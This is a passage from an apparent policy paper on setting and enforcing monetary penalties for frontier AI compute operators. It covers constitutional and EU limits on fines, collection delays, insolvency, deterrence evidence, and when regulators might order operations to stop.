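The test still gives legislatures a lot of room to set high penalties. In *Yates v. Pinellas Hematology* (2021), a federal appeals court upheld penalties of about $1.18 million against a medical practice whose 214 false claims had cost the government $755.54. The penalties were more than 1,500 times the loss, but they were the lowest the statute allowed.

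By comparison, a penalty of four times the gain looks modest, and running a data center without required security is worse than leaving out a form. The weak point is the detection multiplier, which accounts for $1.8 billion of the $2.4 billion. The Supreme Court has given mixed signals about such multipliers in cases on punitive damages, the extra sums that juries award to private plaintiffs. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), it accepted that a hard-to-detect injury may justify a higher award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it gave no weight to a state court's argument that the insurer would face punishment in at most one case in 50,000. It also said that few awards of ten or more times the harm would be constitutional.

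Those cases don't govern penalties that a legislature has set, but a judge might still draw on their reasoning. The safest course is for the legislature to write a multiplier for each class of violation into the statute and explain the reasons for it. A court would then review the legislature's judgment, which it should respect under *Bajakajian*, rather than a regulator's guess about p.

The penalty for an unreported training run is more vulnerable to challenge. The earlier estimate was $500 million for a $100 million gain, and the operator could argue, as Bajakajian did, that it had only withheld information. The government would answer that it can't check a dangerous model in time if it isn't notified of the run. That answer would be stronger if this reason were written into the statute.

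The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Excessive Fines Clause protects corporations. Colorado's supreme court held in 2019 that it does, in a case about daily fines totaling $841,200 against a small company without workers' compensation insurance. It also held that ability to pay is relevant and that courts should assess each day's fine separately. Under that approach, a judge would compare $40 million with one day's violation, and a large total from a long violation would not by itself make the penalty look excessive.

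### The right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in most federal lawsuits over money. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for fraud through in-house judges. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling might call into question more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose penalties.

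AT&T and Verizon tried to extend the ruling to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had ordered them to pay about $57 million and $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. One appeals court struck down AT&T's penalty and another upheld Verizon's. In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled eight to one for the FCC in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026).

The FCC won because its penalty orders aren't binding. If a company doesn't pay, the Justice Department has five years to sue, and it must prove the whole case to a jury without relying on the FCC's findings. Until it does, the FCC can't seize assets, charge interest or use the unpaid order against the company in other proceedings. The securities regulator, by contrast, could collect its penalties at once, for example by garnishing wages.

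The carriers had already paid, and Justice Thomas, the lone dissenter, would have given them refunds because they had believed in good faith that they had to pay. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, nevertheless describes the case as one that conservatives lost while achieving their larger goal. Companies now know that they can leave such a penalty unpaid until the government sues. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests that more of them may do so, although a trial is expensive and bad for a company's reputation.

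An agency that fined compute operators could copy the FCC's procedure, but the process would be slow. News reports exposed the carriers' practices in 2018, and the FCC issued its orders in 2024. If the carriers had refused to pay, the government could have waited until 2029 to sue.

For large penalties, it would be better to let the regulator sue in federal court without first issuing an order. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can let an agency litigate on its own, so that it doesn't depend on the Justice Department's priorities and staff. Non-binding orders would suit small penalties, which many operators would rather pay than fight. Congress could also let operators choose between an agency hearing and a jury trial, since a company that chooses the hearing has arguably waived its right to a jury.

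If a licensing agency suspended the licence of any operator that ignored a penalty order, the order would probably become binding in practice. The agency would then lose the defence that saved the FCC, which was that its orders were not binding. The agency could still suspend a licence over the violation itself, but it should prove the violation again in the suspension proceeding and let the operator contest it.

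*Jarkesy* left an exception for some statutory duties that have no close equivalent in the common law. An agency might argue that a duty to report training runs qualifies. A duty to maintain reasonable security looks more like ordinary negligence law, so a legislature would be unwise to rely on the exception.

If a jury found that the operator in the worked example had started up early, a judge could probably set the amount. The Supreme Court held in *Tull v. United States* (1987) that the right to a jury in a civil penalty case covers liability but not the size of the penalty. The $2.4 billion penalty would therefore satisfy the Seventh Amendment if the government sued for it in court, but not if an agency imposed and collected it on its own. The Excessive Fines Clause binds the states but the Seventh Amendment doesn't, so whether a penalty under a state licence requires a jury would depend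 on that state's own rules.

### Europe's limits

Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, penalties must not be disproportionate to the offense. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine that the Commission imposes under the AI Act.

EU law is fairly favorable to deterrence as a reason for larger fines. In *Musique Diffusion française* (1983), a competition case, the Court accepted that the Commission could raise fines for practices that remained common because they were profitable. A $2.4 billion fine on the $100 billion parent would be 80% of a 3% cap, a far larger share than the biggest privacy fines reached, so the Commission would have to explain why this violation deserved it. The fine would probably survive in court if the decision set out the gain and the chance of detection. The same fine on the stand-alone company would fail at once because it is far above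 the cap.

The Charter also forbids punishing anyone twice for the same offense, and the Court treats heavy administrative fines as punishment. Volkswagen relied on this rule after its diesel emissions scandal. Italy's consumer authority had fined it €5 million in 2016, and German prosecutors fined it €1 billion in 2018. The German fine became final first, and in 2023 the Court held that it could block the Italian one. Two authorities can both impose penalties only if clear rules allow it, they coordinate, and the total is proportionate.

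Under a compute licence, a small fine from one regulator could block a large one from another. If a privacy regulator fined an operator €5 million for a security lapse and that decision became final, the operator would argue that the licensing regulator could no longer punish the same lapse. The law should specify which regulator goes first and how the second should account for the first one's fine. US law is less restrictive because civil penalties rarely count as punishment under the constitutional ban on double jeopardy, and federal and state governments may each punish the same act.

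### How much regulators collect

Ireland's Data Protection Commission enforces privacy law against many of the largest US technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. It publishes the status of every fine. By 20 April 2026 it had imposed €4.04 billion in fines and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%. One fine on Meta accounts for €17 million of the amount collected.

The table shows that the regulator had collected 20 of its 23 fines below €1 million, many of them on public bodies, but only one of the 12 larger ones. The other 11 were under appeal. In September the Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google another €403 million over its use of location data. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay its latest Irish fine* (2026) then put the total imposed at about €4.5 billion, of which barely €20 million had been paid.

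These companies' nonpayment is legal. Under Irish law, a fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it, and the regulator can't collect while an appeal is pending. A company with a large fine therefore has a good reason to appeal even if it expects to lose.

The oldest appeal in the table concerns a €225 million fine imposed on WhatsApp in August 2021, after an inquiry that began in December 2018. In February 2026 the EU's top court reversed a lower court and ruled that WhatsApp could challenge the penalty (The Irish Times, *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026)). Appeals can also be delayed by related cases, as when an Irish judge put Meta's appeal on hold until an EU court had ruled (Echo Live, *Meta challenge over €265m fines will not be heard until after EU decision*). Meta is also disputing whether the Irish constitution lets a body that isn't a court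 impose such large penalties. AT&T made a similar argument in the United States.

Some of the delay comes before there is a fine to appeal. A 2018 complaint against Facebook had reached only a draft decision by May 2026, when Ireland's High Court rejected Meta's challenge to the draft. The Law Society of Ireland's *Meta’s challenge to DPC draft decision fails* (2026) reports that up to €430 million is at stake.

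Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* reports that in 2026 the Irish High Court upheld the violations behind TikTok's €530 million fine and rejected most of the company's 11 grounds of appeal. But Ireland's Data Protection Commission had also ordered TikTok to suspend data transfers and bring its practices into line, and the courts put those orders on hold during the litigation. Digital Policy Alert's *Supreme Court dismissed Data Protection Commission appeal* dates the latest ruling on the hold to 30 April. If a court suspended an order to close a data center, the operator could keep earning $10 million a day throughout its appeal. A licensing law should therefore let security orders take effect immediately unless the operator can show a court that it is likely to win.

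### What delay does to a penalty

An unpaid penalty is like a loan from the state. The table shows the cost, in today's dollars, of the $2.4 billion penalty to an operator that can earn 10% a year on the money it hasn't yet paid.

| Payment after | Cost, no interest | Expected cost at p = 1/4 | Cost, 4% interest | Expected cost at p = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | $2.4 billion | $600 million | $2.4 billion | $600 million |
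| 2 years | $1.98 billion | $496 million | $2.15 billion | $536 million |
| 5 years | $1.49 billion | $373 million | $1.81 billion | $453 million |
| 8 years | $1.12 billion | $280 million | $1.53 billion | $383 million |

With a five-year delay and no interest, the operator expects to pay $373 million for a gain of $600 million. To deter it, the final payment would have to be about $3.9 billion, the original penalty plus interest at 10%. That would exceed a 3% cap for the $100 billion parent, so the law should not count interest toward the cap.

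Charging interest on an unpaid penalty only partly offsets the operator's gain from delay if the rate is below the operator's own return. ABC News' *Top EU court dismisses Google appeal of $4.5 billion antitrust fine* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the EU's top court dismissed Google's last appeal against a €4.1 billion antitrust fine from 2018. Google then paid €4.6 billion including interest, according to The Next Web's *Google’s record EU fine won’t just punish Google*. The interest comes to about 12% over eight years, or 1.5% a year. If Google could earn 10% a year on its money, this was equivalent to paying about €2.1 billion in 2018.

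The incentive to delay is stronger for a company that borrows at high rates. At 14%, roughly what CoreWeave's junk bonds pay, each year of delay in paying a $2.4 billion penalty would save $336 million in interest, enough to fund extensive litigation.

A bond is a promise by a bank or insurer to pay if the operator loses. It protects the state if the operator runs out of money during the appeal. At an assumed fee of 1%, a $2.4 billion bond would cost the operator $24 million a year, while it could earn $240 million a year by keeping the cash. So a bond secures payment, but the operator still has a reason to delay. A cash deposit secures payment and removes that reason, provided the state returns it with interest if the operator wins.

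EU financial rules require a company that appeals a Commission fine to pay provisionally or provide a guarantee, and this should apply to AI Act fines too. The European Commission has five years to collect an AI Act fine once it is final. That period pauses while a court suspends payment, so an operator can't avoid paying by waiting.

In the United States, an agency following the FCC's model can't charge interest or demand a deposit before trial. A statute could compensate by directing the court to add a return on the gain up to the day of judgment, much as the EPA's BEN model does, and then apply the multiplier. After the judgment, ordinary interest and an appeal bond can fill these roles, though the usual federal interest rate is only the rate on one-year government debt.

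### When the operator can't pay

Shavell's 1986 paper on the judgment-proof problem showed that a company ignores any liability beyond what it owns. Coffee's *"No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick"* (1981) had already described what this means for corporate fines, a problem he named the deterrence trap. In his example, a company worth $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime. If its chance of getting caught is below 10%, no fine it can pay will deter it.

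In the notation used here, a company with wealth W can be deterred only if p is at least G/W. For a $600 million gain, that means:

| Operator | Wealth it can lose | Lowest p that can deter it |
|---|---|---|
| Large parent | $100 billion | 0.6% |
| Indebted specialist | $2 billion | 30% |
| Single-site subsidiary | $50 million | None |

The wealth figures are assumptions. The specialist might own $50 billion of data centers and owe $48 billion on them, so its shareholders would have only $2 billion to lose. Any penalty above that would fall on its lenders, who didn't decide to start up early. In a US liquidation, penalties rank behind ordinary creditors' claims, so the state might collect nothing.

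The FCC has faced this problem on a small scale. A broadcaster named Polynice has run an unlicensed radio station since at least 2012 and has received penalty orders since 2013. According to Radio Ink's *SCOTUS Rules FCC Penalties Require Jury to Collect*, he didn't dispute the facts of his latest violation and argued only that he couldn't pay.

A company that is short of cash may still be able to pay a penalty over time. The facility in the worked example earns about $3.65 billion a year in operating profit, so the $2.4 billion penalty equals about eight months of profit. Spread over ten years at 7% interest, it would cost about $340 million a year. The stand-alone company could afford that unless its lenders had first claim on most of the profit.

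Coffee proposed another way to reach future profits, the equity fine, in which the company would pay in new shares instead of cash. If a company worth $20 billion owed $2.4 billion, it would issue enough shares to give the state's fund 12% of the total. Existing shareholders would lose the same amount as with a cash fine, but the company would keep the money it needs to run its facility safely. The method fails if the shares are nearly worthless. The fund should sell its stake promptly, because a government that owns part of an operator might be reluctant to penalize it again.

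Reducing penalties for companies that can't pay rewards owners for keeping a subsidiary underfunded. A regulator should look at the parent company's finances before granting any relief, and should offer more time to pay before it offers a reduction.

### Parents, bonds and insurers

Under US law, a parent company usually doesn't owe its subsidiary's penalties. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, the Supreme Court held that a parent is liable only if it misused the subsidiary's separate legal identity or ran the polluting facility itself. Proving either can take years. A licence can avoid the dispute by requiring the parent, before the facility opens, to guarantee every penalty. The EU's undertaking rule makes parents liable more readily, but a signed guarantee is simpler to enforce there too. If several investors share a facility, each should guarantee the full amount,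 leaving them to divide it among themselves.

An operator without a wealthy parent company could provide financial assurance, meaning money or a promise of money that the state can draw on. US regulators already require this from operators of coal mines and hazardous waste sites to cover cleanup costs. At the assumed 1% fee, assurance of $2.4 billion would cost 0.2% of the facility's annual revenue. A heavily indebted operator would pay more or have to pledge assets it has already pledged to lenders.

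The form of the assurance determines who bears the loss. A surety, the company behind a bond, pays the state and then recovers the money from the operator. An insurer normally bears the loss itself. If a policy covered the whole $2.4 billion and the premium didn't depend on the operator's conduct, the operator would earn $600 million by starting up early, at no extra cost. Even if it had to pay the first $500 million itself, its expected cost would be only $125 million.

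Inspections by the insurer wouldn't solve this, because an operator can choose to start early the day after an inspection. The law should probably require insurance for harm to other people and forbid it for penalties. US power reactors, for example, must each carry $500 million of liability insurance, while Britain's financial regulator bars firms from insuring against its fines.

### Who bears the cost

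Taxpayers would bear part of a penalty if the company could deduct it. At a 25% tax rate, a deductible penalty of $2.4 billion would cost the operator $1.8 billion. US law generally forbids the deduction, but it allows one for restitution and for money spent to comply with the law, if the settlement identifies the payment as such. An operator that persuaded the regulator to relabel $1 billion of its penalty as either of these would save $250 million. Regulators should therefore decide the tax treatment at the same time as the amount.

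Customers may have agreed to reimburse the operator for penalties. Suppose an AI developer wants a cluster early and promises to cover any fine. The operator then gains $600 million and pays none of the fine. The developer will weigh the fine against its own gain, perhaps $1 billion from releasing a model before its rivals. Together they gain $1.6 billion, so if the chance of a penalty is p = 1/4, the penalty would have to be $6.4 billion to offset that gain. A licence should either ban such indemnities or let the regulator include the customer's gain when setting the penalty.

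Without an indemnity, an operator can't easily pass a penalty on to customers through higher prices, because competitors that obeyed the law don't have the same cost to recover. It can do so more easily when computing is scarce or its contracts let it bill customers for regulatory costs.

Shareholders bear most of the remaining cost. After a long appeal, some of them will have bought their shares years after the violation, and those who profited from it may have sold theirs.

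Managers may pay none of the penalty themselves. Suppose an executive owns 0.1% of the company, and an early start would raise the value of that stake by $600,000. A $2.4 billion penalty with a one-in-four chance of detection would lower it by the same amount on average. The executive's shares then give no net reason to wait or to start early, so a $5 million bonus for opening on schedule is enough to favor starting early. The executive may also have left before the company is penalized.

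Taking back the bonus after a violation would cost the executive only $1.25 million on average, because three in four violations go unpunished. The condition F ≥ G/p also applies to individuals, and here it requires a personal penalty of at least $20 million, which may be more than the executive owns. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, argue that the state should exhaust a person's wealth through fines before turning to prison, because fines cost society less.

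They also argue that a company facing the right penalty will act as society would want, even when people who work for it cause the harm. A board that expected to pay $2.4 billion would have good reason to tie bonuses to a lawful opening. A company penalty works less well for a company that can't pay, or whose directors will be gone before the appeal ends. For those companies, the licence could require a named executive to certify before startup that the facility meets every condition. An executive who certified this falsely could face a personal penalty and a ban from running licensed facilities. The law would have to forbid the company from reimbursing the penalty, because Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, lets companies cover an executive's fines if the executive acted in good faith.

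## When a fine becomes a cost of doing business

When a company pays a large penalty in full and carries on as before, critics say the fine has become a cost of doing business. An analyst at Thomson Reuters told Markets Media that this had happened even with billion-dollar fines on banks. The phrase covers three different failures, and each needs its own remedy.

| What has gone wrong | Sign | Remedy |
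|---|---|---|
| The expected penalty is below the gain | The operator carries on after the regulator gives it notice | A larger penalty or better detection |
| Managers treat the fine as the price of permission | The fine appears in a budget or contract before the violation | Penalties that escalate, with the licence at risk |
| The fine is large but changes no decision | The same violation recurs under the same managers and procedures | Personal penalties and ordered changes in management |

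Before it gets a notice, an operator may continue a violation in the hope that nobody will find out. After the notice, detection is almost certain, so an operator that continues apparently gains more than it would lose even from a certain penalty. The Southaven stormwater penalties were probably far below the cost of waiting. But an operator may also continue because it believes it is obeying the law. DataOne disputed that its generators in Vineland needed permits, and it kept running them after inspectors had seen them.

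If a company planned for penalties before the violation, that is strong evidence that it treats them as a cost of doing business. For example, it may have included penalties in its plan for opening a data center, or a customer may have promised to cover them. A reserve in the company's accounts is weaker evidence. US accounting rules require a company to record a loss once it is probable and the company can estimate it, so a reserve usually concerns something the company has already done.

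Repeat violations can also mean that the penalty is too small. If the penalty clearly exceeded G/p, the operator's gain divided by the chance of detection, and the operator still repeated the violation, the cause is probably inside the company. The managers who chose to violate the rule may have lost nothing personally, or the violation may have been an oversight, such as forgetting to remove a former contractor's administrator account. A larger fine helps prevent that kind of oversight only if it leads the company to check its accounts.

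### Prices and sanctions

Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, defined a price as money paid to do what is permitted, and a sanction as a detriment imposed for doing what is forbidden. A $20 parking meter charge is a price, while a $20 parking ticket is a sanction. A sanction makes a person's costs jump when they cross from permitted to forbidden conduct, whereas a price does not, according to a summary of the article by Living Economics, an educational website.

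Suppose a licence gives operators seven days to fix a known security flaw, and an operator saves $2 million for each day it is late, up to $20 million after ten days. If the regulator charges $1.5 million for each late day, the operator will take all ten days, but at $2.5 million it will take none. Even a small error that moves the price across $2 million therefore reverses the result. If the regulator instead imposes a single penalty for missing the deadline, and is certain to detect the delay, penalties of $30 million and $60 million both make the operator fix the flaw on time, because both exceed the $20 million it could save.

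Cooter concluded that officials should use prices when they can measure the harm but don't know how much of the activity is best, and sanctions when they know the right standard but can't measure the harm well. A charge per liter suits a data center's water use, since the value of water is fairly easy to estimate and the cost of saving it varies between operators. A sanction suits the protection of model weights, because experts can describe adequate security much better than they can estimate the damage from a stolen model.

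An operator can still treat a sanction as a price. If the chance of detection is one in four, the $60 million penalty has an expected cost of $15 million, and missing the deadline by ten days is profitable again. Living Economics suggests that choosing the right standard matters more than the size of the sanction, because most people obey a reasonable law. That is less reassuring when a company has compared the expected penalty with the profit from missing the deadline.

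### The day-care experiment

The best-known evidence that people can treat a fine as a price comes from day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 20-week study of ten private centers in 1998. The centers closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with the children when parents came late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six randomly chosen centers began to charge 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, while the other four continued without a fine. The six centers dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

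| Average late arrivals per center per week | Six centers with the fine | Four centers without |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after the day-care centers removed it. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not decide between them. One is about social norms. Parents had seen the teacher's patience as a favor they shouldn't abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. The other requires only self-interest. The contract didn't say what would happen to parents who came late, so they may have feared something serious, such as the center expelling their child. When the center announced a fine of 10 shekels, they concluded that this was the harshest penalty they would face.

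The experiment is weak evidence about companies. The fine was only about what a babysitter charged for half an hour. Parents were sure to pay it if they came late, whereas companies often escape detection. Gneezy and Rustichini expected that a large enough fine would reduce lateness, and noted that many American day-care centers charge more, in proportion to the delay, and seem to have few late parents.

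The explanation based on self-interest does apply to companies. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 5% chance that the regulator would close its facility for 90 days over some violation. At $10 million of profit a day, closure would cost $900 million, so the expected cost is $45 million. If the regulator then publishes a schedule setting the penalty at $5 million, and the operator concludes that the regulator will no longer close the facility, the new fine has weakened deterrence. The regulator should therefore state in any published schedule that it can still suspend the licence.

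### Evidence that penalties change corporate conduct

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, examined 217 large American pulp and paper mills that reported their water pollution every month. The data for 1988 to 1996 include 423 violations but only 24 fines, averaging $48,000. When a regulator fined one mill, the statewide violation rate fell by about two-thirds over the following year. The reduction shrank to roughly 27% in the second year.

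Nearly all of the fines' effect on violations came from mills learning about the regulator. Other mills in the state responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection reduced violations less than an extra fine did. A 10% larger fine reduced violations by only about 1% more.

The effect of a fine seems to depend on what people expected beforehand, which can explain both this result and the apparently opposite day-care result. The mills knew that regulators ignored most violations, so a fine showed them that this regulator was willing to act. The parents had feared something worse than a fine and concluded from it that the center was mild.

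A frontier compute regulator might get a similar effect, since there are few operators and all of them would watch the first case closely, but it should not expect $48,000 to be enough. Only about 2% of the mills were in violation in an average month, and the savings from exceeding a pollution limit were presumably modest. The mills also reported their own emissions each month, and Shimshack and Ward found no sign of false reports, whereas an operator hiding a training run would not report it.

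#### Penalties that escalate

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, studied how the EPA treats repeat offenders under the Clean Air Act. The agency labels the worst of them high priority violators, inspects them more often and fines them more heavily. The working-paper version describes a Texas oil refinery that got this label in 2011, after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak. When the refinery had another small release in 2012, its fine was twice what it would otherwise have been. It lost the label in 2013, after making two investments in pollution control.

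The study estimated how much escalation matters using a model of when plants decide to invest, fitted to over 2.3 million quarterly records. In a simulated system that charged every violator the same, pollution damage would be 164% higher if total fines stayed constant. Keeping pollution constant instead would take 519% more in fines. These results are simulated and depend on the model describing plants' decisions correctly.

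An example shows why escalating fines are efficient. Suppose an operator can avoid a yearly violation by installing a $100 million security system. Detection is certain, and the operator discounts future costs at 10% a year. A flat fine of $8 million a year has a present value of $80 million, so the operator will pay it forever. If the fine is instead $4 million the first time and $12 million a year after that, the operator faces future fines worth $120 million once it has paid the first one. It will then install the system, and the state will have collected only $4 million.

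Raising the penalty for each repeat violation suits duties that recur, such as checking customers or patching software. It does little to deter an operator from starting early, which can happen only once per facility and may earn the operator $600 million. A lenient first penalty would let the operator keep most of that gain.

#### Fines alone or in combination

A broader review, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), is less encouraging about fines. Across 80 estimates from 58 studies of corporate crime, punitive sanctions alone had no significant deterrent effect on companies. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections and cooperation with industry, had a significant deterrent effect, but not consistently across types of study. Only combinations of measures consistently deterred both companies and individuals.

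The paper mills may be less of an exception than they seem, because the fines there came on top of monthly reports and about one inspection per mill each year. The review also pools very different kinds of conduct. *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018), a later article by the same researchers, describes meta-analysis as problematic for a subject as loosely defined as corporate crime. The review is decent evidence for combining fines with inspections, but it can't show that a $2.4 billion penalty would fail, because few past corporate penalties were anywhere near that size.

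Large companies may also respond to different measures than small ones. *When and why do plants comply?* (2005), a study of air pollution at 116 pulp and paper mills, found that mills owned by larger companies reacted less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions.

### Large technology companies that keep getting fined

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the US Federal Trade Commission $5 billion for breaking a 2012 order about its users' privacy. This was about 9% of the company's revenue for the previous year, or 12 weeks of profit, and far more than any earlier American privacy penalty. On the day newspapers reported that the commission had approved the settlement, Facebook's shares rose 1.8%, which added roughly $10 billion, twice the fine, to the company's value.

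Facebook had told investors in April that it expected to pay $3 billion to $5 billion, so its share price already reflected most of the cost. The July news mainly removed the risk of something worse, so the rise in the share price doesn't prove that the fine was too small. Whether it was too small depends on how much Facebook gained from the violations, and the commission didn't publish a figure for that. Rohit Chopra, one of two commissioners who voted against the settlement, objected that Facebook could pay the penalty and still turn a profit with its business model intact.

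The settlement also created an independent privacy committee on the board and required Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, to certify compliance every quarter. The company, now called Meta, says it has since spent more than $8 billion on its privacy program. But in 2023 the commission alleged that the company had violated the new order too, which Meta disputes.

Google's record in Europe is longer. The European Commission fined it €2.42 billion in 2017 for favoring its own shopping service, €4.34 billion in 2018 over its Android phone software and €1.49 billion in 2019 over search advertising. Courts later reduced the Android fine and annulled the 2019 fine. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google another €2.95 billion for favoring its own advertising technology, and said it had raised the amount because this was the third time Google had broken the rules. The fine equaled about 1%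 of the 2024 revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet, or about 13 days of its profit.

These cases concern different products, so they don't show Google repeating one violation. But the Commission dated the advertising conduct to 2014, so it continued through the fines of 2017 and 2018. Google may have believed the conduct was lawful, as it still maintains, or it may have decided that the advertising profits were worth the risk. The fines alone don't show which, though Google's internal forecasts might.

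In its 2025 decision, the Commission also ordered Google to stop the practice and propose a remedy within 60 days, and suggested that Google might have to sell part of the business. A company this profitable probably worries more about a forced sale than about the fine.

### Reputational loss

A company may lose much more than the fine if its customers stop trusting it. In 2009 a British newspaper compared fines from the country's financial regulator to a quarterly phone bill. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) tested whether investors also saw the fines as a routine expense.

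Britain suited the study because its regulators at the time announced a case only once, after setting the penalty. Unlike in the Facebook case, there was usually no earlier news to blur the effect. From 341 cases between 2001 and January 2011, the study used 40 that involved listed companies and had no leaks or other confounding news. It measured how far each share price moved, over three days, from what the wider market would predict. It then subtracted the fine and any compensation, and treated the rest as reputational loss.

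| Who was harmed | Cases | Change in share price | Change after subtracting payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors | 26 | −2.62% | −2.31% |
| Third parties | 14 | +0.24% (not significant) | +0.43% (not significant) |
| All | 40 | −1.68% | −1.41% |

On average, the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine, but all of it came from cases where the company had harmed its own customers or investors. When the victims were outsiders, as in money laundering cases, the company's share price didn't fall. This makes sense if reputational loss consists of getting worse terms from the people a company trades with. Customers the company has cheated will want a discount next time, while those who read that it harmed somebody else may not care.

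Studies of pollution support the same conclusion. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost market value when news of a violation broke, but only about as much as they had to pay in legal penalties, so reputational damage added little or no deterrence. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, confirmed this and found the same in newer data. They also found that the average legal penalty had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the companies' market value.

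Most violations of a compute licence would harm outsiders. Unpermitted turbines harm the neighbors, and a hidden training run or a false customer check endangers the public. The customer may even benefit by getting its computing sooner or with fewer questions. By the earlier estimate, an operator must expect to lose $500 million if caught with an unreported training run, and nearly all of that would have to come from the penalty.

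If a security lapse exposed customers' model weights, however, an operator worth $50 billion that suffered the average loss for harming customers would lose about $1.2 billion in market value on top of any fine. That is more than the $1 billion required for such a lapse in the earlier table. A regulator still shouldn't reduce the fine to account for this loss, because the British sample was small and consisted mostly of financial firms, larger companies tended to lose a smaller share of their value, and an AI developer tied to a five-year contract can't easily leave.

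In a column for VoxEU, Armour, Mayer and Polo concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties when the victims are third parties. A regulator of AI computing facilities has the same reason to do so. It could also try to create some reputational loss by publishing violations in a form that customers, lenders and the permitting offices for an operator's next site will read.

### Is it acceptable to pay and violate?

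Some economists would accept a fine that works as a price, provided the price is right. Suppose a storm cuts the power and an operator runs its backup generators for three days longer than its permit allows. The extra exhaust does $200,000 of harm, and the operator's customers avoid $5 million of losses. If the operator pays the $200,000, and the money reaches the neighbors, everyone is better off than if the operator had obeyed the permit. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972), the classic account of such arrangements, calls this a liability rule. Under such a rule, anyone may damage another person's entitlement by paying a value that a court or regulator sets.

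They also saw why the law doesn't treat everything this way. If a thief had to pay only the value of what he stole, people could take whatever an owner refused to sell. The law also forbids the sale of some especially important entitlements, even when both sides are willing. They call this inalienability.

Another objection is that charging a price does not express condemnation. Cooter (1999), in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, argues that when courts express anger, they signal commitment and help people coordinate on what to expect of each other. An engineer may refuse to help hide a training run if hiding it is an offense, but go along if it is a budgeted expense. A regulator that relies on employees to report violations would receive fewer reports if it let operators pay for permission.

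Much of this dispute is about whether a sum of money can capture the full harm. It roughly can for the generators, because the harm is modest and money can make up for most of it. The harm from stolen model weights is larger, and money can't make up for it because nobody can recall the copies. Estimates of that harm can also differ a hundredfold.

Even a fine equal to the expected harm can leave a high risk of disaster if operators choose to pay it. Suppose each violation has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the regulator charges the expected harm of $1 billion. If 50 operators each find it worth paying once a year, they will commit 500 violations in ten years, with a 39% chance of at least one disaster. The state would have collected $500 billion, half the damage from a single disaster.

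Even if the operators' gains of more than $500 billion from those violations left society better off on average, that would justify pricing the violations only if people were indifferent to risk on this scale and money could compensate them. Neither is true if the disaster kills people. Pricing also lets the companies decide how much danger everyone else accepts, and the ones that choose to pay will be those with the most to gain, which are not necessarily the safest. For harm that nobody can undo, the law should forbid the violation and set a penalty that deters every operator.

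### When to order an operator to stop

Sometimes no penalty will stop a violation, either because the operator cannot pay enough (the deterrence trap) or because its gain is not mainly financial. A founder who controls an AI company might care more about being first to build a more capable model than about losing $2.4 billion, and a customer backed by a foreign government might reimburse any fine. In these cases G is effectively unknown, and a regulator that estimates it from profits will set the penalty too low.

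Fines also work too slowly when the danger is immediate. If the regulator finds that a facility's model weights are exposed to the internet, a daily fine gives the operator a reason to fix the problem within the week, but a thief could copy one terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The regulator should order the operator to disconnect the machines immediately, before it works out the penalty.

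An order is needed if an operator continues a violation after notice, or if one more day of violation could do irreparable harm. Late paperwork meets neither condition, but running a facility without working security meets the second immediately, however much the operator offers to pay.

The threat of closure also deters violations. At $10 million a day, a 240-day closure would cost the operator in the worked example $2.4 billion, the same as the penalty, but the operator wouldn't have to raise cash to pay it. The closure would also hurt every customer that depends on the facility, perhaps including hospitals and banks. Operators know this and may doubt that the regulator would ever close the facility, just as the day-care parents concluded that the owner would never expel a child.

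The regulator needs orders narrow enough that it will use them. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority sometimes restricts a firm's business, for example by stopping it from taking on new clients, and the International Compliance Association's *Lessons from recent regulatory enforcements* describes such restrictions as harder for firms to deal with than a fine. A compute regulator could forbid new customers, training runs above a set size or additional chips, while letting the facility keep serving existing customers. An operator that broke the rules to grow faster would find it hard to write off a six-month freeze on growth as a cost of doing business.
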